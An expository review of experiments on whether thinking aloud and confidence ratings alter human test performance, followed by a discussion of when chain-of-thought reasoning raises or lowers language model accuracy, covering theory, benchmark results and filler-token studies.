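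Psychologists sometimes ask people for a number instead of an explanation. In a judgment of learning, a person studies a pair of words, such as "bread–butter," and then immediately estimates how likely they are to recall "butter" later when they see "bread." Psychologists use these ratings to find out how well people monitor their own memory.

Double, Birney and Walker (2018) combined 19 experiments that compared people who made such ratings right after studying with people who made none. The overall effect on memory was g = .05, with a 95% interval from −.03 to .14. The ratings improved memory for related pairs such as "bread–butter" but had no effect on unrelated pairs such as "bread–lamp."

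Double and Birney discuss two explanations. The first is that people judge a pair partly by how well the words go together, so making the rating draws their attention to that connection, which helps them recall the second word. An unrelated pair has no obvious connection, so rating it doesn't help recall.

The second explanation is that rating the pairs makes people realize that some are much harder than others, so they concentrate on the easy ones. If so, they should remember unrelated pairs less well. A series of five experiments found this, but only when the list mixed related and unrelated pairs and people could decide how long to study each one. In a later study, the difference came mostly from better memory for related pairs. The first explanation therefore fits more of the evidence, though people may also change their priorities when they control their own study time.

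A newer meta-analysis, *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, is much larger, with 344 effects from 175 experiments and 15,079 adults. It establishes that these ratings can change memory and identifies conditions that determine when. The timing of the rating seems to matter only slightly. Double and Birney report another meta-analysis, of 98 effects, in which people who rated after a delay remembered slightly more than those who rated immediately (g = .08).

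The wording of a request for confidence ratings can change performance. Double and Birney describe experiments in which people solving reasoning problems also rated how confident they were that two squares were the same color. These ratings affected performance even though the squares had nothing to do with the problems, and the effect depended on how confident people were in their own reasoning. The effect disappeared when the ratings did not use the word "confident." In a second experiment, replacing "confident" with "likely" partly reduced it. The word "confident" may have reminded people of what they already believed about their abilities.

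## Experiments on test items: when thinking aloud raised, lowered or left accuracy unchanged

Thinking aloud doesn't lower accuracy much on average, but it has produced large gains on some tasks and clear losses on others. Russo and colleagues found both a large gain and a clear loss in a single experiment. Their 24 paid students each came in for five two-hour sessions. They practiced the reporting methods on a number puzzle in the first session and did a different task in each of the other four. Each task had ten practice problems and 45 test problems. Every student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two in which they solved each problem silently and then reported their thoughts. They earned five cents for each correct answer in every condition.

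### Gambles, sums, anagrams and matrices

The gambles task was essentially mental multiplication. In one problem, students had to decide whether a 32% chance of winning $6.90 or a 54% chance of winning $4.30 had the higher expected payoff. The first is worth $2.21 on average and the second $2.32, so a rough guess could easily be wrong. In the addition task, students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. The anagrams were five letters long, such as GORRI for "rigor." Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, show a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and students had to choose the figure that completes the pattern.

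| Task | What Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time per correct answer: silent, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Slower only | Up .20 | 33.8 s, 41.2 s |
| Addition | Slower, and accuracy might change | Down .14 | 14.8 s, 15.9 s |
| Anagrams | Slower only | No reliable change | 14.2 s, 20.4 s |
| Raven's matrices | Slower, and accuracy might change | No reliable change | 35.8 s, 38.4 s |

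A change of .20 means 20 more correct answers per hundred problems. The slowdowns were reliable only for gambles (22%) and anagrams (44%). Only the gain on gambles contradicted the theory.

Russo and colleagues suspected that people worked harder on the gambles because others would hear their mistakes. Multiplying in one's head is tedious, and people are otherwise tempted to take a shortcut, such as picking the gamble with the better odds. The times fit this explanation, because thinking aloud about gambles was the only one of 16 comparisons in which students became both reliably slower and reliably more accurate. A study by Tetlock and Kim also supports it. People who were publicly accountable for their predictions of others' personalities thought in more complex ways and predicted better than those who stayed anonymous.

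If effort explains the gain, the gain might disappear in a real exam, where people already have good reason to avoid shortcuts. Russo and colleagues define reactivity as any change from silent performance in the laboratory, but add that people working silently there may be less motivated than people solving problems that matter to them. So for some purposes, the students who thought aloud may have been the more realistic group.

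The experiment also had few students. Each comparison in the table is between six students who thought aloud and six others who worked silently. Each student solved 45 problems per task, so each group gave 270 answers, but differences in skill between the students could still affect the result. Suppose students' skill at a task varies with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The difference between two groups of six would then have a standard error of about 8 points. A gain of 20 points is unlikely to be chance, but a loss of 14 is less than two standard errors. The researchers' statistical test allowed for some students being better than others overall, but it couldn't allow for a student being unusually good at one task, such as addition.

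A defender of the theory could also object to the practice session. One method that students practiced there asked them to explain why they had looked at each part of a problem, and some may have kept looking for reasons when they were later told only to think aloud. Russo and colleagues checked whether using this method in the main experiment affected later work. Accuracy was almost identical before (75.6%) and after (74.9%) students used it. But everyone had already practiced the method by then, so the researchers acknowledged that only an experiment with a different design could rule out an effect of the practice.

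### Why talking might disrupt mental addition

Memory load is the obvious explanation for the loss on addition. Someone adding 347, 586 and 129 gets 22 in the right-hand column, so they keep a 2 and carry 2. The middle column, with the carry, makes 16, so they keep a 6 and carry 1. While adding the last column, they must remember both the carry and the "62" they already have, and talking can interrupt the silent rehearsal of these digits. Russo and colleagues increased the load by forbidding students to go back to an earlier column, and used an eye tracker to check that they complied.

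But speaking can also help memory, because people remember things better when they hear them. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Merz in which hearing their own voices helped people do simple arithmetic, and they suggest that saying partial results aloud may have helped with the gambles too. Whether speech helps or hurts may depend on how much time and attention the task leaves for it. Each gamble took more than half a minute, which left pauses for talking. Each sum took about 15 seconds, and adding single digits is partly automatic for most adults, so putting each step into words may have been extra work when students had no attention to spare.

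This explanation does not easily account for the students who reported their thoughts afterward. They added in silence, so talking could not have interrupted them, yet their error rates on addition did not differ reliably from those of the students who thought aloud. Some of these groups had only three people, so the comparison is weak. If the result is real, it suggests that expecting to report can cause some of the errors. Russo and colleagues propose that people may memorize a few of their steps to have something to say later, which would use up memory needed for the sum.

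Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes in a game similar to Mastermind. Players had up to eight guesses, and after each one they learned how many digits were right and how many were in the right place. Half thought aloud, and the rest worked as they liked. With unlimited time, those who thought aloud solved 72% of the codes, compared with 62% for the others. With 25 seconds per guess, the figures were 44% and 38%. Thinking aloud had no reliable overall effect on success, time or how demanding people found the work, and time pressure did not change this.

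The screen kept every earlier guess and its feedback in view, so players could look up what they had forgotten. This may be why the result differs from that for addition. Thinking aloud did have an effect when players were interrupted. In most games, a small matching task interrupted play every 15 to 25 seconds, and people who thought aloud took 3.7 seconds to respond to it, compared with 3.4 for the others. When only a visual signal announced the interruptions, the people who thought aloud also solved more codes (63% against 39%). Hertzum and Holmegaard found no explanation that fitted all their measures, so this gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

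Most written tests let people jot down partial results, which should protect them from the kind of loss of accuracy that Russo and colleagues found. The risk is greater on mental arithmetic, or on any test where people must remember information they can no longer see or hear.

### Older adults on Raven's matrices

*How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) compared thinking aloud with silent work among 30 younger and 31 older adults. Thinking aloud did not affect mental multiplication, although that task also requires people to remember partial results. According to Double and Birney, it also made no difference to memory for word pairs or to comparing pictures of cubes. It only affected performance on a short form of Raven's matrices, where the older adults who thought aloud did better than those who worked silently. The younger adults did not benefit, consistent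 with the lack of a reliable effect among Russo's students.

The advantage was .73 standard deviations, or 11 points on an IQ scale. Fox and Charness then repeated the experiment with 30 more older adults (average age 73) and found an advantage of .92 standard deviations, again only on Raven's. The replication makes a chance result much less likely, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. If half the older adults in each experiment thought aloud, combining the two experiments gives a rough 95% interval of about 4 to 20 IQ points.

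The 11 points are a conversion from scores on one short test. The same people gained nothing on the other tasks, so the result doesn't mean that talking made them more intelligent in general. But if a tester compared older adults who thought aloud with published norms for people who took the test silently, many would look considerably more able than if they had taken it silently too.

Nobody has established why older adults benefited. Double and Birney report that Fox and Charness tested whether talking helps them shut out irrelevant information and found no evidence that it does. Age also mattered in a study by Karbach and Kray, described by Hertzum and Holmegaard, in which thinking aloud helped five-year-olds switch between tasks but did not help nine-year-olds. One explanation is that five-year-olds still guide themselves by talking aloud, while older children have replaced this with silent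 inner speech. That doesn't explain the gain at 73, but it is another reason not to assume that results from students apply to everyone.

### The Game of 24

The largest of these experiments used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. Given 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, a player could subtract 5 from 11 to get 6, divide 8 by 2 to get 4, and multiply the results. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recruited 700 people online and assigned 640 to think aloud and 60 to a control group that was not asked to speak. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

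On the problems that both groups received, people who thought aloud solved 49% and the control group solved 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .067). The think-aloud group also took significantly longer per problem, at 125.1 seconds compared with 117.7 (p = .008). Because of the three-minute limit, working more slowly may explain some of the four-point difference in accuracy.

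The comparison has less statistical power than the total of 700 people suggests, because the control group worked on only three of the 20 sets of ten problems. Each of those three sets was assigned to 20 people in the control group and 32 who thought aloud, so the comparison involves about 60 and 96 people respectively. If each attempt is treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about one. The true interval is wider, because attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other. The four-point loss is also close to the average loss from thinking aloud in earlier experiments, equivalent to about three points.

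The excluded trials are a bigger problem. The researchers dropped 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because participants stayed silent or said nothing about the puzzle. They then dropped anyone who had lost at least half their trials. After a few smaller exclusions, 4,947 trials from 541 people remained. The control group had no recordings to screen, so its distracted or uninterested members stayed in.

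These exclusions could have biased the comparison in either direction. If people went quiet because a problem took all their attention, or because they weren't trying, removing those trials would make thinking aloud look better than it was. But some people may have seen the answer at once and typed it without speaking, and removing those successes would make thinking aloud look worse. As a rough calculation, suppose the researchers excluded the same share of trials, 23%, from the three sets used in the comparison. If people had solved 30% of the excluded problems, the true rate for the think-aloud group would be about 45%, and the loss would double. If they had solved 70%, the rate would be about 54%, and there would be no loss. Comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they spoke, would avoid this bias.

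The study also pushed people to talk more than a classic think-aloud experiment does. Software checked the microphone every 20 seconds and told quiet participants to say more. After each problem, people rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who answered 3 or lower out of 5 received another reminder. Russo and colleagues needed a prompt only about once every 50 problems. Online researchers may have no better way to get people to speak, but frequent reminders also interrupt them.

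Wurgaft and colleagues also asked whether the same problems were hard in both conditions. The problems' success rates correlated .79 between people who thought aloud and people who did not, and .83 between two groups who both thought aloud. The two correlations did not differ reliably (p = .74), so they found no evidence that talking made some problems easier and others harder. However, people can use different methods and still find the same problems hard. For example, problems that could be solved only with division had a success rate of 20%, compared with 59% for the rest, and would probably be hard with almost any search method.

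Other experiments have found changes in the process without a change in the result. Russo and colleagues describe a study of consumer choice by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who thought aloud chose the same products as those who did not, but their later reports suggested that they had organized the choice more around product features and less around brands. In *Does the thinking aloud condition affect the search for pulmonary nodules?* (Littlefair and colleagues, 2012), seven specialists in medical radiation looked for small growths on 30 chest X-rays, once in silence and once while thinking aloud. Their accuracy did not change reliably. But when they thought aloud, their eyes took longer to reach the first growth, and their first look at it was shorter. These eye movements show that the search was different, but seven people are too few to establish that accuracy was unaffected.

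### Critical thinking and trick questions

Few experiments have used the kind of test for which developers usually collect verbal reports. Norris (1988) did so in *Informal Reasoning Assessment*, giving 343 senior high school students from four schools a multiple-choice test of critical thinking. One group took the test normally. Four others reported their thinking on every question, and examiners asked them leading questions to see whether this would alter their reasoning. All students received a score for correct answers, and those who gave reports received a second score for the quality of the thinking they described.

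The five groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, and the four reporting groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their thinking. This result is more surprising than it would be for plain thinking aloud, because leading questions can suggest new ideas. Perhaps critical thinking items already require students to consider reasons, so asking for them adds little. If so, the result would not carry over to a test that students can pass with a memorized procedure.

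Norris's experiment had a larger sample than most think-aloud experiments, but it could still have missed a modest effect. If the groups were equal in size, about 69 students took the test normally and 274 gave reports. A true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or nearly four points on an IQ scale, would then reach significance only about half the time. A difference of that size could matter to a tester who needs to know whether individual students passed.

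Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, studied the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of ten trick questions. In one, you are running a race, pass the person in second place, and have to say what place you are now in. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. Researchers usually assume that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect and that people who give the tempting answer did not.

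Byrd and colleagues randomly assigned 99 people on a university campus to think aloud or take the test silently. They told the 47 who thought aloud not to plan what they said or try to explain it. They detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of correct answers or tempting wrong answers. However, with groups this size, even a difference of .4 standard deviations would go undetected about half the time. Their follow-up study of 102 people online had no silent group, so it did not test this effect.

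The control group, which worked silently, did not take the test in the normal way either. After every question, both groups had to say whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which soon gave them reason to suspect traps. This could have made the control group reflect more and hidden an effect of thinking aloud. Performance fell slightly over the course of the test, so the follow-up questions did not obviously help. But to learn how people do on the test as researchers normally give it, the experiment would need a group that was asked neither to think aloud nor to answer the follow-up questions.

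The recordings were more informative about what the test measures. In the campus study, raters found signs of reflection in 80.2% of correct answers and none in 71.5% of the tempting wrong ones. The other 19.8% of correct answers, and 31.5% in the online study, came without any stated reason or second thought, so the usual scoring would credit these people with reflection they had not shown. The test still did better than the older mathematical version. Byrd and colleagues cite a study by Szaszi and colleagues in which 77% of correct responses on that version began with the correct answer.

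These percentages are estimates. A person who says only "second" may have considered "first" and rejected it before speaking, and the raters would then count the answer as unreflective. People may therefore have reflected more than the recordings show, even if talking did not change their scores. The raters also agreed only moderately about whether a response contained a reason.

Researchers sometimes rely on weaker comparisons to show that thinking aloud is harmless. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* compares scores on mathematics items shared by two studies, only one of which had participants think aloud. The averages were 54.42% and 58.46%, and the paper treats the lack of a significant difference as an indication that thinking aloud had no effect. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so a difference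 in ability could have hidden a real effect. The gap of four percentage points is also as large as the one in the Game of 24.

Some "think-aloud" instructions ask for something that would be expected to help. In *Thinking aloud*, McClintock, Pesco and Martin-Chang (2014) tested 12 children with a language impairment and 12 without, aged about ten. Both groups answered more comprehension questions correctly after putting their understanding of a story into words as they read than after reading without interruption. Saying what a passage means requires more than voicing thoughts as they occur, so this gain is probably a benefit of self-explanation.

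### Rating confidence on Raven's matrices

Scores can change even when people don't speak or give reasons. Double and Birney had students rate their confidence after each problem on Raven's matrices, while a control group solved the same problems without ratings. The students who gave ratings scored higher overall and took no longer to respond.

Confidence ratings might help everyone, for instance by making them monitor their work more carefully. Or they might remind people of what they already believed about their own ability, which would help only those who believed they were good at reasoning. To find out which explanation was right, Double and Birney gave older adults several reasoning tests and a questionnaire about their confidence in their reasoning. The participants then all took another test, Raven's matrices, but only some rated their confidence during it.

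The two groups had the same average score only because the gains of self-confident people canceled the losses of people who doubted themselves. Differences in reasoning ability did not explain the pattern. A reminder of their ability plausibly encourages confident people to persist with a hard problem and leads others to give up. This effect would not require extra memory load or the kind of explanation that Ericsson and Simon's three levels were designed to classify.

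Such ratings can therefore change what a test measures. Suppose two people would each solve 20 problems in silence, but one is confident and the other is not. If giving ratings raises the confident person's score by two and lowers the other's by two, they score 22 and 18. A tester would mistake the effect of their difference in self-confidence for a difference in reasoning ability. The ratings would also seem to predict performance better than they should, because self-confidence would now affect both the ratings and the scores.

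Double and Birney describe further experiments in which confidence ratings had mixed effects. On a timed reasoning test, people who gave ratings were more accurate on the problems they attempted, but their total scores were no higher. On another test, people who gave ratings solved more problems than the control group but did worse when the experimenters unexpectedly asked them about the rules they had been using. The rules had been on the screen throughout, so people could do the task without learning them. Those who gave ratings may have concentrated on getting each item right rather than on working quickly or learning the rules.

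The effect also seems to depend on the task. One study found that confidence ratings made no difference to accuracy on general knowledge questions, though it compared separate experiments. If the difference between tasks is real, it may be because persistence matters less on general knowledge questions. Another minute on a Raven's problem may reveal the pattern, but someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia is unlikely to work it out by trying harder.

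## What a chain of thought adds to a model's computation, and where accuracy rises

A language model's written steps are part of the process that produces its answer, whereas thinking aloud, in theory, does not change how people solve a problem. Writing steps can therefore raise a model's accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points on some mathematics tests, but it makes almost no difference on many other tasks.

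### How a written step feeds back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). To choose the next token, the model makes one pass through the stack. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, both at the current token and at earlier ones, but it can't use results from higher layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can follow one another in a pass, and the limit is the same for easy and hard questions.

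Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes a chain of thought as feedback through the tokens the model has already written. A written result goes back in at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers to process it.

Suppose a model is asked to start with 17 and then add 25, 38, 46 and 59. To answer directly, it has to compute the total, 185, within its layers. It might form 42 in an early layer, 80 a few layers higher, and then 126 and 185. If it runs out of layers before the last addition, it has to guess.

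With a chain of thought, the model can write 17 + 25 = 42, then 42 + 38 = 80, then 80 + 46 = 126, and finally 126 + 59 = 185. Each line requires only one addition, of two numbers already in the text. But mistakes carry forward, so if the model writes 43 in the first line and makes no other error, it will end with 186.

A model that answers directly doesn't have to add the numbers in the written order. Its layers could add 17 to 25 and 38 to 46 at the same time, or total the units (35) and the tens (150) separately.

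### The chance of an answer, summed over traces

A model that writes its reasoning can produce many different traces for the same question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) splits the process into two draws: the model draws a trace given the question, and then draws an answer given the question and the trace. The overall chance of answer a is therefore a sum over every possible trace c:

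p(a | q) = Σ p(c | q) × p(a | q, c)

Here q is the question together with the request for steps, p(c | q) is the chance that the model writes trace c, and p(a | q, c) is the chance that it then gives answer a.

For the addition problem, suppose that 90% of traces have every total right and that the model answers 185 after 98% of them. The other 10% contain an error, and the model still answers 185 after 5% of those. The chance of answering 185 is then .90 × .98 + .10 × .05, or about 89%.

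The probability of a direct answer is p(a | q′), where q′ is the question with an instruction to answer immediately. It need not equal the 89%, and might be 40% or 95%. Someone who reads a single trace has seen one term of the sum that gives the 89%, and a direct answer involves no such sum.

By the same formula, a trace would be useless if p(a | q, c) were the same for every trace c, because the model's answers would not depend on what it wrote. Researchers can test whether the content of a trace matters by supplying part of it themselves. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures a model's chance of success when it continues from a given partial trace, and finds that weaker models can benefit from steps written by stronger ones.

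Supplied text can also lower accuracy. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages into the traces of reasoning models. For example, a model working on a polynomial might have to continue from partway through a passage about photosynthesis. Accuracy fell with every kind of passage, even rambling that wasn't about any problem. When asked whether a passage was helpful, most models could recognize the rambling and the irrelevant material, yet they still tended to continue an irrelevant passage once it was in their own trace. The answer therefore depends on what the trace contains, at least when the text comes from outside the model.

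### Why a request for steps does not fit Levels 1 to 3

A chain-of-thought prompt most resembles Level 3 of Ericsson and Simon's three levels of verbalization. It calls for content that the task alone might not have required, and it may push the model toward a method that is easy to write out step by step.

Verbalizing reasons can help both people and models, but the benefit has different causes. In Wilder and Harvey's experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, people who thought of reasons silently did as well as people who said them aloud. They could produce a reason, keep it in mind and use it without speaking. A model that writes nothing can still form intermediate results in its layers, but it can't feed them back into its first layer.

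Levels 1 and 2 fit less well. Level 1 assumes that the thought is already in words, but a direct answer comes from hidden activations, with no inner speech for the model to voice. Level 2 seems to fit better than Level 1, because some of those activations correspond to intermediate facts or numbers that the model could put into words. But Ericsson and Simon predict that Level 2 leaves the sequence of thoughts largely unchanged, whereas a model that has written an intermediate number can start later calculations from it.

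Working on paper is a closer human comparison. A student who writes down 42 no longer has to keep it in mind and can look at it when adding 38. The page is therefore not a neutral record of how the student does sums mentally.

People usually work silently unless an experimenter asks them to talk. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), modern models often write out steps without being asked, because their training data are full of worked solutions. When such a model is tested with and without "think step by step" in the prompt, it produces a chain of thought in both conditions. For a silent control, the experimenter has to forbid the steps or leave no room for them in the output.

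### What the theory establishes

A computer can add a list of whole numbers in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the list is. A transformer with enough precision could in principle do the same. Other problems seem to need more stages as the input gets longer. One example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a series of shuffles. Theorists widely conjecture that the number of stages this takes must grow with the number of shuffles.

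*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that written steps remove this limit. Any calculation can be broken into elementary logical operations, such as "true if both inputs are true." At each written step, the transformer looks up the inputs to one operation, computes the result and writes it down for later use. With T steps, even a transformer with few layers can carry out a calculation of T operations.

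They also trained small transformers on problems of both kinds. On the five-object shuffling problem, accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements could solve it.

This might have been because those models saw more information during training. To check, Li and colleagues trained other transformers to predict the intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. These models had the extra information but still did badly on the shuffling problem, so what mattered was being able to reuse the results.

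*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that what a transformer can compute also depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. If the number grows only logarithmically, from about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens to about 20 for a million, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can keep track of something that changes with each new token, such as the position of the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, such as the square or cube of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

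These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights as inputs grow without limit. They don't show what a particular model has learned, and several rest on unproven conjectures. A theorem by Chen and colleagues needs no conjecture, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that, for a real model with 28 layers, it guarantees failure only on prompts so long that writing down their length would take more than 10³⁴ digits. Theory therefore gives good reason to expect written steps to help most when each calculation depends on the one before, but only experiments can show how many steps a given model can do without writing them down.

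### Where accuracy rises

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the language-model counterpart of Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis. Sprague and Yin's team searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

On average, chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking coin flips), 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logical reasoning. On all other tasks together, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because writing steps takes more computation. A fairer comparison would spend the same computation on direct answers, for example by asking each question in several ways and combining the results.

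The results are not independent, because there are about 11 comparisons per paper, and researchers may choose to test chain of thought on tasks where they expect it to work. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own experiments with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. They found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems, and up to 41.6 points on MATH, a harder mathematics test. Chain of thought brought little or no gain on common-sense questions, such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day.

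On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output. This is strong evidence that the gain comes from calculation. But it is less useful for predicting which questions will benefit, because an equals sign appears in the output only after the model has started calculating.

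Solving a word problem involves turning it into equations and then solving them. Sprague and colleagues tested these steps separately and found that chain of thought helped mainly with the second, as the feedback account would predict. Models did even better when they wrote the equations and passed them to a conventional solver.

Kurtulush tested the account more directly by comparing questions that need different numbers of steps. When answering directly, the models could write at most 32 tokens on most tests, which left no room to write out the steps. With a chain of thought, they could write up to 2,048. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K.

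| Calculation steps needed | Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct answers became much less accurate beyond three steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought barely fell. The last row covers only 14 questions (one correct with direct answers, 13 with a chain of thought), but the row above it covers nearly 300 and shows a gap of more than 70 points. The number of steps can't be the only difficulty, because direct answers were wrong on almost half of the one-step problems, which have no intermediate result to carry forward.

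The models might have seen these problems in training and remembered some answers, so Kurtulush repeated the experiment on the same kinds of problems with new names and numbers. Chain of thought gave this model an advantage of 59.8 points on the new problems, compared with 53.9 on the originals, so memory is unlikely to explain the advantage.

Across three models, chain of thought added between 54 and 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, but only 0 to 4.6 on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. Kurtulush had predicted that it would lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC, but it did not. The models already answered 82% to 95% of the ARC questions correctly without steps, which left little room for a gain. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.5% on ARC with and without chain of thought, although chain of thought corrected 39 of its answers and made 39 others wrong.

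### Reasoning models with thinking on and off

The three models in Kurtulush's experiment date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. A survey from June 2026, *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, still cites Sprague and colleagues for the general pattern, but those results come from prompting, and reasoning models are trained to reason at length. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small model with a thinking mode that can be turned on or off.

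| Test | Accuracy: off, on | Average tokens: off, on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 82.2%, 92.0% | 1,004, 4,680 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.7%, 61.7% | 4,636, 11,596 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 84.5%, 90.3% | 612, 2,338 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 42.8%, 53.1% | 1,504, 7,615 |

The largest gain, 41 points, was again in difficult mathematics. But with thinking turned off, the model still wrote about 1,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500, which is ample space for working. The table therefore compares shorter reasoning with longer reasoning, and probably understates the gain over answering immediately.

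Some gains fall outside mathematics and logic. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared models with thinking on and off as they judged the feelings expressed in a text. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when the models had to choose among fine-grained emotion labels. On simpler judgments, it lowered performance in 36% to 57% of comparisons. Choosing an emotion label isn't symbolic in Sprague and colleagues' sense, so their division doesn't cover every case. Perhaps the models benefit from weighing similar labels against one another, but the comparison doesn't test this.

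Other evidence fits the older pattern. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark in which extra thinking generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. In 72 other domains on the benchmark, extra thinking adds little or nothing, and it can do harm on some simple questions.

### More text, or useful text?

Writing out reasoning steps gives a model both intermediate results and more passes through its layers. Researchers separate these effects by replacing the steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. If filler helps as much as real steps, the content of the steps doesn't matter.

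In a 2022 experiment discussed by Li and colleagues, a model had to write filler before answering, one dot for each token a solution would have needed. It did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a dot carries no result back to the first layer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) later found that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose.

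Some larger models now benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler between the question and the answer for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used chains of equations. In a shortened example, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. It must first work out that da is 81 to get the answer, 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

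The gain depended on the task. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall one fact and add a number to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. When it had to recall and add two facts, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model couldn't work on a question it had not read.

Filler can help because the model processes each dot through its layers, and later tokens can use the resulting hidden activations. Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models used them by taking the stored activations at the dots from one equation problem and putting them into the run for another. This changed the answer about 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the problem the activations came from.

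Dots give the model more room to work in parallel, but they don't allow a longer series of dependent calculations, because each layer can still draw only on the layers below it. Brauer and colleagues saw signs of this in the activations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a direct answer, but spread over the dots, whereas with written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They made this comparison by eye on a single task, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't prove that the two methods are distinct.

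The filler results therefore show that extra computation alone can produce part of the gain on short problems, but this doesn't mean that longer reasoning is better. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, point out that simply comparing long and short traces is misleading, because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times and paired traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

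For most of the reasoning models, the longer trace made almost no difference on MATH-500, lowering average accuracy by 0.5 points (95% interval from 1 point lower to no change). The DeepSeek-R1-Distill family gained 1.9 points. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as putting the answer back into the equation. Restating or elaborating on earlier steps didn't help.

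Wang and Reid also padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. For six models, the padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points compared with the concise solution alone. Accuracy was 2 to 25 points higher with a fuller account of the reasoning than with a padded solution of about the same length. These results are consistent with the gains from dots, because Brauer and colleagues gave filler to models that had no written steps and had to do all their computation in their layers, whereas the padded solutions already supplied the steps.

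## Tasks on which reasoning in words lowers accuracy, in people and in models

A chain of thought makes little difference on many tasks outside mathematics and logic, and on a few it lowers accuracy sharply. Psychologists have spent decades studying tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this research to predict where a chain of thought would hurt models' accuracy. They adapted six of these tasks and gave them to models with and without a chain of thought. On three of the tasks, most models also did worse when they reasoned in writing. Results on the other three were mixed.

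A shared result need not have a shared cause, because Liu and colleagues had to change every task to make it suitable for models.

### Recognizing a face

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, half of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick him out of eight similar faces. Of those who had described him, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing, which means poorer recognition or judgement of something hard to put into words after describing it.

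*Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) presents two versions of the experiment, repeated by laboratories in ten countries. When people described the robber just before seeing the faces, as in the original, they made 16.3 percentage points fewer correct identifications than people who had listed countries and capitals (95% interval 12.1 to 20.5). All 22 laboratories found a loss. When people described him straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, the loss across 31 laboratories was 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2), and none of those laboratories could have distinguished its own result from zero.

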